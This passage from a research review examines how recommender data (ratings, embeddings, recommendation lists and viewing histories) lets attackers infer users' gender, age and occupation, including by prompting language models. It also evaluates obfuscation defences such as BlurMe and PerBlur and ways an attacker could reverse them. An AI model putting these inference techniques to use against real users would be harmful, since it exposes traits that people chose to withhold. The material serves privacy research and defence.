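| Gender | 0.419 | 0.50 | 0.496 |
| Age, seven groups | 0.182 | 0.21 | 0.234 |
| Occupation, 21 groups | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.089 |

Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson call the signal weak but consistent. For gender, the score does not even establish a signal, because random guessing would do as well. A classifier can beat the "always male" score simply by answering "female" some of the time. The scores for age and occupation are slightly better than random guessing. (The study describes its F-scores as macro-averaged, but the published baselines for age and occupation match an average weighted by group size, so the table uses weighted averages for those two rows.)

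The study also trained the recommender with users' attributes as an extra input. On MovieLens 1M, this hardly changed how much the lists revealed about those attributes. The gender score rose to 0.502, and the occupation score fell to 0.087.

*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* reports higher figures because most of its attackers know more. All of them have each target's top 20 films. The table shows each attacker's best accuracy on MovieLens 1M when the attacker knows the attributes of 90% of the labelled pool. The baselines are those calculated earlier from the dataset's counts.

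| What the attacker has | Gender | Age, seven groups | Occupation, 21 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority baseline) | 71.7% | 34.7% | 12.6% |
| Lists only | 71.0% | 35.0% | 12.8% |
| Lists and the recommender's film embeddings | 73.8% | 37.3% | 16.7% |
| Lists and the text of film titles | 73.9% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| Lists, titles and other users' viewing records | 76.4% | 46.5% | 21.4% |

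The attacker in the bottom row, the most accurate in the study, has the viewing records of up to 90% of the users who share them. To imitate the service, the attacker trains several standard recommenders on these records and keeps the one whose lists most resemble the real ones. On MovieLens, plain matrix factorization reproduced about 62% of the real top 20. The attacker then extends each target's list from 20 films to 50 by adding similar ones, and trains a classifier that learns how much weight to give each film.

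Most of the gain probably comes from learning which films attract the same people, because that lets the classifier generalise from films it has seen to films it has not. Extending the lists further, from 50 films to 120, raised accuracy for gender only from 75.3% to 75.6%. This is unsurprising, since the attacker computes the extra films from the original list and general knowledge about films.

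The attacker that used only recommendation lists was no more accurate than the majority baseline, but the lists may still be informative. Its F-score for gender was 0.64, which is better than guessing under either equal or size-weighted averaging of the two groups.

*Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* uses a better control. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as "user 5 likes film A" or "user 5 has gender female", and the study's models predict missing links from numbers learned for each user, film and type of link. One such model makes the recommendations, and the attacker trains a smaller one to predict the gender link for 10% of the users. Using top-ten recommendation lists, the attacker was right for 71% of these users on both Yahoo Movies and MovieLens 100K. When random films replaced the recommendations, accuracy fell to 51% and 52% respectively.

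The random lists show that the attacker was not just answering "male" every time, so the real lists must contain information about gender. But 71% of MovieLens 100K users are men, so always guessing "male" would have done as well as the attack. The study compares its result with a coin toss, which makes the attack look more useful than it is.

A single recommendation list contains a small signal, which becomes useful only with outside knowledge about films or other users. All three studies use one list per person, so none tests an attacker who collects someone's recommendations for months and sees many more films.

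### Whether the model reveals more than population correlations

An attacker who predicts gender from an embedding may be learning something about one user from the model, or may be applying a general pattern, such as more men than women rating war films. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare the attack with one that does not use the model.

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares attribute inference attacks on ordinary classifiers with imputation, which fills in a missing value from its correlations with the known ones. Imputation needs sample data from the population but no access to the model under attack.

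The experiments used two datasets. One has 925,128 records from Texas hospitals, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The other has 1,676,013 records from the 2019 US census data, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year. For each dataset, a neural network was trained on 50,000 records, and then one field, such as ethnicity, was hidden from the attacker.

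An attacker who can only query the model tries each possible value of the hidden field and picks the one that makes the model most confident in the person's known outcome. Earlier attacks of this kind often did worse than always guessing the most common value. An attack that combined the model's confidence with imputation was one to five percentage points more accurate than imputation alone, which Jayaraman and Evans do not consider a significant extra risk.

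They argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure because the harm comes from confidently identifying members of a minority. They had each attacker pick the 100 people, out of 10,000, whom it judged most likely to be Hispanic in the hospital data or Asian in the census data. These groups made up about 28% and 6% of the records, respectively. They also introduced an attacker who can look inside the network. This attacker finds the ten neurons whose activity best tracks the hidden value and combines their output with imputation. The table gives the share of the 100 picks that were correct.

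| Attacker | 5,000 sample records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital data: imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Hospital data: imputation and queries | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Hospital data: imputation and neurons | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| Census data: imputation, no model | 91% | 25% | 55% |
| Census data: imputation and queries | 89% | 27% | 60% |
| Census data: imputation and neurons | 87% | 85% | 73% |

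An attacker who could read the neurons did much better than one without the model when few sample records were available, but with 5,000 records the model gave no advantage beyond the margin of error. The census figures somewhat overstate the advantage with few records, because imputation did worse with 500 records than with 50, which suggests that the imputation network trained badly.

However, the attacker had extracted the population's correlations from the model, not individual records. The neuron attack worked about as well on people outside the training data as on people in it. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the 39 or so most exposed hospital patients from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed.

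Recommenders differ in one important respect. The hospital model trained on patients' ethnicity, whereas the recommenders of Resheff and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues never saw anyone's gender, so they cannot have memorised it. They can only have stored a summary of each person's ratings. A matching test would go as follows:

1. Train a recommender on the ratings of some users and keep other users out.
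2. Give one attacker the target users' ratings, and the gender of a few labelled users with their ratings. This attacker trains an ordinary classifier, the counterpart of imputation.
3. Give another attacker the same data and the recommender's embeddings.
4. Ask both to pick the 100 users most likely to be women, with 50, 500 and 5,000 labelled users.
5. Repeat the test on the users kept out of training, computing their embeddings from their ratings while holding the film embeddings fixed.

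If the embeddings helped only when labels were scarce, and helped equally for users kept out of training, the result would match that of Jayaraman and Evans. This is likely, because a recommender trained on everyone's ratings has learned which films go together, while an attacker with 50 labelled users has not. In a rough version of this comparison, from the four-attacker study of recommendation lists, an insider with the recommender's own film embeddings did no better than an outsider with film titles, although the two used different classifiers.

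The test would not justify attacks on embeddings by people who lack the ratings. The embedding is their only source of information about a particular user, and everything they infer beyond the majority baseline comes from that user's own data.

### Why differential privacy does not promise to stop the inference

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a computation would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. The parameter ε sets how strict the guarantee is. Removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and 2.72 for ε = 1. The usual method adds random noise to the result.

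The noise only has to be large enough to hide one person, so it is small compared with a pattern shared by thousands of people. Suppose 513 of the 1,709 women on MovieLens 1M and 650 of the 4,331 men have rated a film, so women are twice as likely to have rated it. To publish these two counts with ε = 0.1, the service adds noise with a typical size of 14 to each. An attacker's estimate of the ratio will usually fall between 1.9 and 2.1, which is nearly as useful as the exact value. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) proves that, in general, the ratio of two noisy counts closely estimates the true ratio when the counts are large. Publishing counts for thousands of films takes much more noise, since one person can affect hundreds of counts.

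*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) gives an example similar to inferring traits from film ratings. An analyst can use a differentially private analysis to learn how Facebook likes correlate with sensitive traits, then infer those traits for anyone whose likes are public. The guidelines attribute the loss of privacy to the visibility of the likes, not to the analysis that found the correlations.

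Jayaraman and Evans tested this by retraining their models with ε = 1. On the hospital data, the neuron attack stayed about as accurate, although the model's accuracy on new patients fell from 46% to 30%. On the census data, the attack became slightly more accurate, apparently because the noise made some neurons track race more closely.

A user embedding summarises one person's ratings, so a strict differential privacy guarantee covering that person would make the embedding nearly the same whatever they had rated, and therefore useless for recommending films to them. A recommender can apply differential privacy to what it learns from many users, such as film embeddings, but it has to leave each user's own embedding informative.

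### Whether inference from correlations violates privacy

Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy fails here or correctly permits a harmless inference. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which analyses the protection of the 2020 US census, takes the position that an inference violates someone's privacy only if their own data made it possible. On this view, the census does not breach a resident's privacy if a statistician infers something about them from the make-up of their community and would have inferred the same had they not answered.

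The main argument for this view is that banning such inferences would prohibit all learning from data. For example, a study that finds that smoking causes cancer changes what everyone can infer about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) warns that blocking these inferences entirely would prevent most scientific knowledge. It also acknowledges that newcomers can find this gap in the guarantee contradictory and that the issue caused conflict over the 2020 census.

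*Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012) proposes measuring privacy by how much better an adversary can guess a private fact after seeing what someone released. It objects that differential privacy does not limit this gain and ignores the correlations within a user's data. According to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), papers making related objections began to appear in 2011, and one called independence between people's records differential privacy's main assumption. The guarantee does not need that assumption. It limits the effect of one person's record, but it does not limit every inference about that person.

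Jayaraman and Evans take a position between the two. If the correlations are already public, releasing a model adds no risk. If they are not, a model that reveals them can expose people, and a correct guess can harm someone whether or not their own record was in the training data. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because people can prevent leaks of their own records by withholding them, but they cannot withhold a population's correlations.

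Gender inference from ratings uses both kinds of information. The classifier learns the general pattern from labelled users, and no single one of them affects it much. Predicting a particular user's gender also requires that user's ratings, embedding or recommendations. If the service deleted user 5's row, it could not classify user 5, so user 5 has grounds for complaint even under the narrower definition when the service applies the classifier.

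The guidelines' defence that the user chose to make the likes public applies to ratings on a public profile. It is much weaker for ratings given privately to a service to get recommendations, and weaker still for embeddings, which users never see. Critics and defenders of differential privacy could therefore agree that a service that infers a gender the user withheld has used that person's data in a way they did not choose, even if they disagree about whether publishing the underlying correlations wronged anyone.

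## Inference from stereotypes and by language models

The attacks described so far learn from labelled users. An attacker who has none can instead use stereotypes about who likes what, for example that men watch war films and women watch romances. These stereotypes can come from surveys or from language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, including much writing about films and their audiences.

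### A survey of genre preferences

From November 2023 to March 2024, Roy and colleagues asked people to rate 21 film genres from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They recruited respondents through social media and email and kept 630 responses, 401 from men and 229 from women. Nine in ten respondents were 35 or younger, and nearly three-quarters were students or teachers.

Roy and colleagues asked survey respondents about their own tastes, not about what they thought men and women like. The survey therefore measured real differences in preference, though the researchers call them gender stereotypes. These differences are more useful to an attacker than popular beliefs.

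They then predicted each respondent's gender from the 21 answers with logistic regression. Ten genres made a statistically significant difference:

- Liking action, war, adventure, comedy, crime or horror films pointed to a man.
- Liking family, animation, romance or drama films pointed to a woman.

Action had the largest effect in favour of men, with an odds ratio of 5.4. This means that among people who gave the same answers about every other genre, the odds of being a man were 5.4 times as high for those who liked action films a lot as for those who did not like them at all. Roy and colleagues read the figure as men preferring action 5.4 times as much as women do, which is a different claim. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for action of 2.1 to 14.2.

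Most of these directions agree with the genre differences that Strucks found in the MovieLens ratings, which are more than 20 years older than the survey. The exception is comedy, which pointed to men in the survey, while on MovieLens women gave comedies a larger share of their ratings than men did. An attacker who relied on the survey would wrongly count every comedy a MovieLens user rated as evidence that the user is a man.

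### Adding the genres to trained classifiers

For each user, Roy and colleagues counted how often the genres on the male list appear among the films the user has rated, and did the same for the female list. A film that is both an action film and a romance adds one to both counts. They trained four classifiers on 80% of the users, using the rating matrix with and without these counts. XGBoost and AdaBoost combine many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives the AUCs on the other 20%.

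| Classifier | MovieLens 1M, ratings only | MovieLens 1M, with counts | Yahoo!Movie, ratings only | Yahoo!Movie, with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.877 | 0.891 | 0.810 | 0.848 |
| SVM | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.850 |
| XGBoost | 0.823 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 0.810 |
| AdaBoost | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.764 |

The counts helped every classifier. In a more careful test with ten-fold cross-validation, logistic regression and the SVM gained only 0.01 on MovieLens, and 0.02 to 0.03 on Yahoo!Movie. The difference makes sense because the average Yahoo!Movie user had rated only 27 films. A classifier learns little about a film that few people have rated, but the counts show which genres it belongs to.

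Roy and colleagues conclude that the ratings contain gender stereotypes, but the experiment shows only that genres add information to a list of film numbers. All of these classifiers train on users whose gender is known, so with a separate count for each genre, they could have learned which genres men and women prefer without a survey. Comparing the two survey-based counts with one count per genre would show whether the survey contributed anything.

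### Guessing from the survey alone

Another calculation by Roy and colleagues comes closer to an attack without labels. They measured the share of users whose ratings fit the stereotype for their gender, meaning that a man's male count is at least as high as his female count, and the reverse for a woman. The share was 74.5% on MovieLens and 72.5% on Yahoo!Movie.

Most users on both sites are men, so labeling every user male would be correct for 71.7% of users on MovieLens and 71.1% on Yahoo!Movie. Labeling users by their higher count beats this majority baseline by at most 2.8 and 1.4 points, respectively.

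Even these gains are overstated, because a user with two equal counts fits the stereotype whichever gender they are, whereas an attacker would have to pick one. On Yahoo!Movie the rule beats the baseline by only 104 users, so the lead would disappear if the attacker labelled ties as male and 104 women had equal counts.

### Asking a language model

An attacker can also paste a list of titles into a language model and ask for the user's gender. The attacker needs no labelled users, training or list of genres. The model can draw on associations with individual films, including films newer than the attacker's data if its training text mentions them.

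Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, did this for a benign purpose. They wanted to remove gender from a recommender whose users had never stated it, so they first had to guess it. Their system, LLMFOSA, uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in three steps:

1. The model writes descriptions of several imaginary people with different backgrounds, ages and professions.
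2. The model takes on each of these personas in turn, receives the titles a user has watched, and infers the user's gender with a short reason.
3. The system pools the answers. In the accuracy test, the majority won.

On MovieLens 1M, a single persona classified 71.9% of users correctly, almost exactly the majority baseline, and the vote classified 76.4% correctly. The table compares approximate results for men and women separately, calculated from the accuracies and F-scores that Xin and colleagues report, with those of logistic regression trained on labelled users.

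| Method on MovieLens 1M | Labelled users | Men correct | Women correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | None | 100% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| One persona, Xin and colleagues | None | 78% | 57% | 72% | 67% |
| Vote of personas, Xin and colleagues | None | 83% | 59% | 76% | 71% |
| Logistic regression, Strucks and colleagues | About 5,400 | 83% | 60% | 76% | 71% |
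| Logistic regression, Roy and colleagues | About 4,800 | 79% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

The single persona is more informative than its accuracy suggests, since it identifies more than half of the women. The vote does as well as the logistic regression of Strucks and colleagues, but that classifier was poorly tuned. The classifier in the bottom row, which gives extra weight to errors on women during training, is clearly better than the language model.

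Voting helped less than it would have if the personas had made independent mistakes. Five independent voters who are each right 72% of the time would produce a correct majority 86% of the time. The personas all come from one model, so they share most of its associations.

The method did worse on music. On a sample of Last.fm users, one persona inferred gender correctly for 69.9% of users and the vote for 71.5%. The F-score of random guesses on that sample implies that about 74% of the users are men, so always guessing "male" would have been more accurate. The vote still identified about half of the women, and its balanced accuracy was about 64%.

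Xin and colleagues also tried to infer gender without labels or outside knowledge. They sorted users into two clusters by their embeddings and treated the clusters as genders. On MovieLens, the three clustering methods classified 57% to 59% of users correctly. Clustering finds the largest differences between users, which may reflect how many films they rate or how old they are more than their gender.

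### Other tests on viewing histories, and on age

Few studies have tested language models on film or viewing histories, and the models in them date mostly from 2023 and 2024. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *RLPF*, had a small Google model summarise up to 50 of a person's film ratings in words. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger model, then predicted the person's gender, age and occupation from the summary alone. Across three kinds of summary, it predicted gender correctly for 72.3% to 73.8% of MovieLens users, at most two points above the baseline. It predicted age correctly for 24.6% to 34.1%, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the group aged 25 to 34. Predicting from a summary is harder than predicting from the full list, because a summary leaves out most of the titles.

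*SimUSER* (2025), which builds simulated users to test recommenders, also uses a language model to infer the age and occupation of MovieLens users. Its results are more positive, with a reported "high degree of alignment" between the inferred and actual values.

A weakness of all these tests is that a model's training text may contain the answers. MovieLens 1M, which includes a file of its users' genders and ages, has been public for over two decades.

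*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) avoids this problem by using data that people donated in February 2026. The data include the YouTube watch histories of 212 Indian users, 174 of them men. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model in the same family as the one in LLMFOSA, identified 96% of the men and 47% of the women. Its accuracy was therefore about 87%, compared with 82% for always guessing "male", and its balanced accuracy was about 71%, the same as the persona vote on MovieLens.

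The model chose the correct one of four age groups for about 41% of the 212 users, while always choosing the largest group would have been right for 39%. The language models' poor performance is surprising because age was one of the easier attributes for classifiers trained on MovieLens ratings. One possible reason, which these studies did not test, is that gender stereotypes about films are common in writing, while a viewer's age shows mainly in combinations of release dates, which a trained classifier can weigh more precisely.

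### Comparison with chat logs and shopping

Zaman and Garimella's main experiment used chat messages rather than ratings. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed the messages in which people stated their age, gender or similar facts. They then compared Llama-3.3-70B, which was given no labelled examples, with an XGBoost classifier trained on labelled data from about 850 of the users. The table gives F-scores weighted by group size.

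| Attribute | Always the largest group | XGBoost, trained on labels | Language model, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age, four groups | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

On the chat messages, the language model did better without labels than the trained classifier. On MovieLens, a well-tuned logistic regression with thousands of labelled users did better than the language model. These results suggest that general knowledge helps more than a few hundred labelled users but less than several thousand. The two kinds of data differ too much to be sure, partly because chat messages are text, which suits a language model. A proper test would give both methods the same film histories and increase the number of labelled users until the trained classifier did better.

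Larger models would probably do better than the system of Xin and colleagues, which used a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). In a trial on 100 chat users, Zaman and Garimella found that accuracy for gender rose from 62% with a model of that size to 76% with one of 70 billion parameters, and accuracy for age rose from 38% to 51%.

In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) tested how well five language models could infer gender from the Amazon purchases of 3,449 Americans who did not share their accounts. About 52% were women, so always guessing "woman" would be right only about half the time. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had F-scores between 0.67 and 0.70. Users had 272 purchases on average, so the modest scores are not due to a lack of data.

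Attackers who can get labels still use them. *From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains its attack on public music playlists from people whose attributes are known. Attackers can also combine the two methods. *ITDR* (2025), a collection of examples for training language models, includes the task of predicting age group, gender and occupation from a list of MovieLens films. Someone who downloads a model trained on such examples benefits from labelled data without collecting any.

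### Whom the guesses get wrong

Stereotypes and trained classifiers both fail for people whose tastes are unusual for their gender or age. But a stereotype can also be wrong about the group, and then it fails for typical members too. In the Amazon data, women bought vehicle lift kits and DVD players more often than men did, yet all five models associated these products with men. A classifier trained on the purchases would have learned to associate them with women.

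In examples of the reasoning in LLMFOSA, the model labelled one user female because the user had rated Disney films and romances but no action films, and another male because of ratings for *Blade*, *Men in Black* and *Crocodile Dundee*. A father who rates the films he watches with his children could easily get the wrong label.

These explanations do not reliably show how the model reached its answer. In an example from Luca and colleagues, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, inferred the same man's gender from his purchases twice. With the ordinary prompt, it answered "female" and cited his trousers, among other items. When the prompt also asked it to avoid stereotypes, it answered "male" and cited the number of trousers compared with skirts and dresses. Across all users, that request lowered the F-scores by only about 0.01, and the models gave no answer in 2% to 7% of cases.

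In the chat logs, the model mislabelled half of the women but only about a tenth of the men. Zaman and Garimella trace many of these errors to an association between technical subjects and men. The model correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over from their full histories, and its explanations often cited familiarity with modern software as a sign of youth. It also missed all 18 people in that age group in the YouTube watch histories.

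More data did not correct these errors. The model identified 46% of the women from the first quarter of their messages and 50% from all their messages. Longer histories help a trained classifier, but they reinforce the error when the inference relies on a false stereotype.

Zaman and Garimella argue that inference from stereotypes violates the privacy of people who fit the stereotype and leads to others being treated as someone they are not. An attacker without labelled users cannot measure the size of the second group, because checking the guesses requires the labels that the method was meant to do without.

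## Experiments that alter the data to hide gender or age

Experiments with defences against attribute inference also show which data the attack relies on, since a classifier that can no longer infer gender after one part of the data is changed was relying on that part. Most of these experiments train the classifier on unaltered ratings and then apply it to altered ones, which simulates an attacker who does not know the data has changed. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and retrains on altered data or otherwise adjusts the attack.

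### BlurMe, step by step

Having shown that a recommender could infer gender, Weinsberg and colleagues tried to prevent it by adding ratings to each profile that are typical of the other gender. Take an invented user, a man who has rated 50 films and whom a logistic regression considers 80% likely to be male (log odds of 1.4). As Strucks and colleagues rebuilt the method, BlurMe treats him as follows:

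1. It trains a logistic regression on unaltered profiles and sorts the films by weight into two lists, one typical of women and one typical of men.
2. It sets the number of ratings to add. At 10% extra ratings, he gets five.
3. It goes down the female list from the top, skips films he has already rated, and takes the first five. On MovieLens, the list begins with *Steel Magnolias*, *Carrie* and *Go West*.
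4. It gives each film the average rating of all its users, rounded to a whole star. Weinsberg and colleagues also tried the rating that the recommender would predict for the user, which made almost no difference.

Suppose each of the five films has a weight of −0.15 per star and an average rating of four stars. Together they lower his log odds of being male by 3.0, to −1.6. The classifier now gives him only a 17% probability of being male, although all 50 of his real ratings are still in the profile.

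Taking films from the top of the list is called the "greedy" strategy. Weinsberg and colleagues also tried picking films from the list at random, either with equal probability or in proportion to their weights. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on MovieLens 1M.

| How BlurMe picks films | No extra ratings | 1% extra | 5% extra | 10% extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.2% | 77.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
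| At random, favouring large weights | 80.2% | 75.2% | 58.6% | 35.5% |
| From the top (greedy) | 80.2% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |

The added scores are averages, so the presence of the films is mainly what misleads the classifier. This fits the earlier evidence that which films a user rates matters more than the scores. The result also shows that this classifier depends heavily on a few large weights. Half of MovieLens users have rated fewer than 100 films, so adding fewer than ten is enough to reverse its prediction for most of them.

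### Reversing the obfuscation

Reducing the classifier's accuracy to 2.5% is a weakness, because an attacker who knows that BlurMe is in use can reverse every predicted gender and be right for 97.5% of users. This attacker would misclassify about 150 of the 6,040 users, compared with roughly 1,200 without BlurMe.

An attacker can also detect the use of BlurMe. Strucks and colleagues plotted the number of ratings per film before and after obfuscation and found sharp spikes. The count for *Persuasion*, for example, grew about tenfold. A real attacker would not have the original counts, but could look for obscure films with implausibly many ratings, perhaps by comparing the data with IMDb. Strucks expected this to work but did not try it.

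An attacker who retrains the classifier would not need the swap. The greedy strategy always adds the top film on the list unless the user has already rated it. If BlurMe altered the whole MovieLens matrix at 10%, all 4,331 men would therefore have a rating for *Steel Magnolias*, and all 1,709 women would have one for *Grand Hotel*, the top film on the male list. Probably few men had rated *Grand Hotel*, a drama from 1932, themselves, so a rating for it would identify most of the women. A classifier trained on even a small number of labelled, altered profiles would learn the pattern.

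### The replication with scaled ratings

BlurMe's effect also depends on how the attacker prepares the data. In the replication by Strucks and colleagues, 10% extra ratings cut accuracy from 76% to 2%, close to the original result. When they divided all ratings by five, the extra ratings cut accuracy only from 81% to 70%.

Strucks could not explain the difference. A likely reason is that the penalty on large weights has more effect when ratings are smaller, as in the earlier inference experiments. The classifier then spreads its weight over many films, so adding a few of them changes the total less.

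Always guessing "male" is right for 71.7% of users, so the 70% accuracy doesn't show that the attack succeeded. It doesn't prove that the defence worked either. When Strucks gave the classifier one rating per user, accuracy was also 70% and the AUC was 0.54, but a classifier with a badly placed cutoff could have the same accuracy and a much higher AUC. Strucks and colleagues reported only accuracy for the test of the defence, and they themselves advise against using accuracy on groups of unequal size.

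Slokom and colleagues later measured AUC with scaled ratings and tuned classifier settings. BlurMe cut the AUC of logistic regression from 0.87 to 0.48 with 5% extra ratings and to 0.22 with 10%. BlurMe can therefore work against a well-tuned classifier too, but adding 10% is too much, because an attacker who reverses the classifier's ranking gets an AUC of 0.78.

When the dataset is small, altering the data too much can leave users worse off than no defence. In Strucks's sample of 400 Flixster users, adding 1% extra ratings lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.67 to 0.22, but an attacker who reversed its predictions would get an AUC of 0.78.

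### How low a defence should aim

Strucks and colleagues suggested that a defence succeeds when the attacker is right for 50% of users, like a coin toss. Strucks's thesis of the same year instead aimed for an accuracy near zero, so that a third party buying the inferred genders would get mostly wrong answers. Strucks acknowledges that an attacker who discovers this can reverse the answers.

Neither target suits groups of unequal size. On MovieLens, a classifier that correctly classified every woman and 30% of the men would have an accuracy of 50% but a balanced accuracy of 65%. Slokom and colleagues aim for an AUC of 0.5, at which neither the classifier's ranking of users nor the reverse of that ranking helps to infer gender.

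### BlurM(or)e and attempts to look real

Strucks and colleagues designed the successor, BlurM(or)e, to avoid the spikes. It stops adding ratings for a film once the film's number of ratings has doubled, and moves on to the next film on the list. It then deletes as many ratings as it added, chosen at random from users with at least 200 ratings, so the total stays almost the same. The table shows accuracy on MovieLens, with the accuracy of swapped answers in brackets.

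| Extra ratings | BlurMe, rebuilt | BlurM(or)e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 1% | 54% (46%) | 64% (36%) |
| 5% | 15% (85%) | 36% (64%) |
| 10% | 2% (98%) | 19% (81%) |

At 10%, an attacker who reverses each prediction still does better against BlurM(or)e than on unaltered data. At 5%, neither the predictions nor their opposites beat the majority baseline.

The limit on added ratings makes the obfuscation harder to see but does not make the films neutral. Suppose 90 men and 10 women on MovieLens have rated a film, so men are about 3.6 times as likely as women to have rated it. If BlurM(or)e adds 100 ratings, all from women, then women become about 3.1 times as likely as men to have rated it. A classifier trained on the altered data would learn to treat a rating of the film as a sign that the user is female. Because women are a minority on the site, this reversal happens whenever ratings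 from women are used to double the count of a film that men were more likely to have rated.

Strucks then altered the profiles of half the MovieLens users and tested whether a classifier could tell them from the real profiles of the other half. Logistic regression separated the halves with 99.5% accuracy for BlurMe and 97.7% for BlurM(or)e, compared with 68% when both halves were real.

The first of Strucks's two remedies was a second layer of obfuscation, which added films typical of real profiles and removed films typical of altered ones. The existing detector's accuracy fell to between 51% and 54%, but rose to between 96% and 99% when Strucks retrained it on the new data. Of these studies, this one shows most clearly that defeating a fixed classifier is little evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts, although the detector was identifying altered profiles, not inferring gender.

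The second remedy, BlurMeBetter, alters the profiles only of users whose gender the classifier infers correctly and with high confidence. In its most cautious setting, it left 2,756 of the 6,040 profiles unchanged. With 10% extra ratings, the detector's accuracy was 79%, and gender accuracy was 19%, the same as for BlurM(or)e. Because the classifier was still wrong about most users, an attacker who guessed that profiles had been altered could still reverse its predictions and get most genders right.

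The dating site LibimSeTi needed much heavier obfuscation than the film sites because men and women there rate mostly different profiles, a difference that a few added ratings cannot hide. With BlurMe, 1% extra ratings lowered the gender classifier's AUC only from 0.99 to 0.95. With BlurM(or)e, the AUC was still 0.65 at 10%.

### PerBlur

Adding the same films to every man's profile makes the obfuscation conspicuous and may add films he dislikes. PerBlur, short for "personalized blurring", is the method of Slokom and colleagues, and picks films that suit the user:

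1. For each film the user has not rated, it counts how many people with similar ratings have rated it, and ranks the films by this count.
2. It keeps only films that are also among the 50 most typical of the other gender.
3. It adds films from the top of the resulting list, with the ratings it predicts the user would give. Like BlurM(or)e, it stops adding a film once the film's count has doubled.
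4. In a second version, it also removes the films most typical of the user's own gender. It removes as many ratings as it added overall, and none from users with fewer than 20.

When Slokom and colleagues left out the restriction in step 2, the classifier inferred gender as well as it did on the original data, probably because the films that suit a person's tastes also tend to fit that person's gender.

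Removing the most typical ratings is especially effective. Adding 1% extra ratings with BlurMe lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.76. When the same number of ratings was also deleted, the AUC fell to 0.75 if they were chosen at random and to 0.59 if they were the most typical ones.

The next table compares the protection with its effect on recommendations for MovieLens. The last column gives the change in nDCG, a score for ranked lists that is higher when films the user liked are nearer the top.

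| Data | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, SVM | Change in nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.82 | |
| BlurMe, 5% extra | 0.48 | 0.42 | −6% |
| PerBlur, 5% extra | 0.59 | 0.52 | +0.2% |
| PerBlur, 2% extra, with removal | 0.53 | 0.46 | −6% |

Slokom and colleagues conclude that PerBlur can hide gender while reducing recommendation quality little or not at all. On this dataset, though, the version that doesn't reduce quality leaves the AUC of logistic regression at 0.59, and the version that brings it closest to 0.5 reduces quality as much as BlurMe does. The small loss is still an achievement, because a recommender can evidently do without much of the information a gender classifier uses.

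The change in recommendation quality was also worse for women than for men. With BlurMe, nDCG fell by 9% for women and 5% for men. With the first version of PerBlur, it fell by 3% for women and rose by 1% for men. The original recommender already gave men better recommendations.

### Whether obfuscation improves recommendations

Strucks and colleagues reported that obfuscation made rating predictions more accurate. With 10% extra ratings, the typical error (root mean squared error) fell from 0.877 stars to 0.839 with BlurMe and 0.847 with BlurM(or)e. They suggest that users with few ratings benefit from having more.

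The improvement could be an artefact of the added ratings. These are rounded averages, so a recommender can predict them to within about 0.3 stars. If they were in the test data as well as the training data, they would lower the overall error to about 0.84 even if predictions of the real ratings had not improved.

Slokom and colleagues guard against this by setting aside 20% of each user's real ratings before altering the rest. In this test, the average error on MovieLens still fell, but only from 0.753 to 0.748 with BlurMe and to 0.750 with PerBlur.

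### Why an attacker might still succeed

All these tests trained the gender classifiers on unaltered profiles. Slokom and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has no information about the obfuscation, and Slokom (2024) keeps this assumption in *Towards Purpose-Aware Privacy-Preserving Techniques for Predictive Applications*. The SVM results show that the protection carries over to a classifier that PerBlur did not use to choose its films, but that classifier was also trained on unaltered profiles.

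A retrained attacker would probably do better, since Strucks's classifier did almost as well after retraining without the 76 films that showed the clearest gender differences. PerBlur leaves most of a profile intact, so a classifier retrained on the altered profiles could probably also do almost as well as before. Retraining would require labelled users with altered profiles. A platform might have these, but they might not be available to someone who stole the data.

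Jia and Gong look for the smallest change to a user's app ratings that misleads a classifier. Their method needed much less noise than BlurMe, which picks entries by a rule of thumb, to lower inference accuracy to the same level. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) obfuscates implicit feedback and measures the result by balanced accuracy. On its music dataset, gender was already hard to infer from the original profiles, so low balanced accuracy after obfuscation is weak evidence for the defence there. On MovieLens, gender was easier to infer, and obfuscation affected the inference more.

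### Removing the type effect from each reply

Ioannidis and colleagues start from the type-bias model of ratings instead of from a classifier. Their "midpoint protocol" removes the effect of the user's type before the service sees the rating:

1. For each film it asks about, the service sends the user δ, half the gap between men's and women's average ratings.
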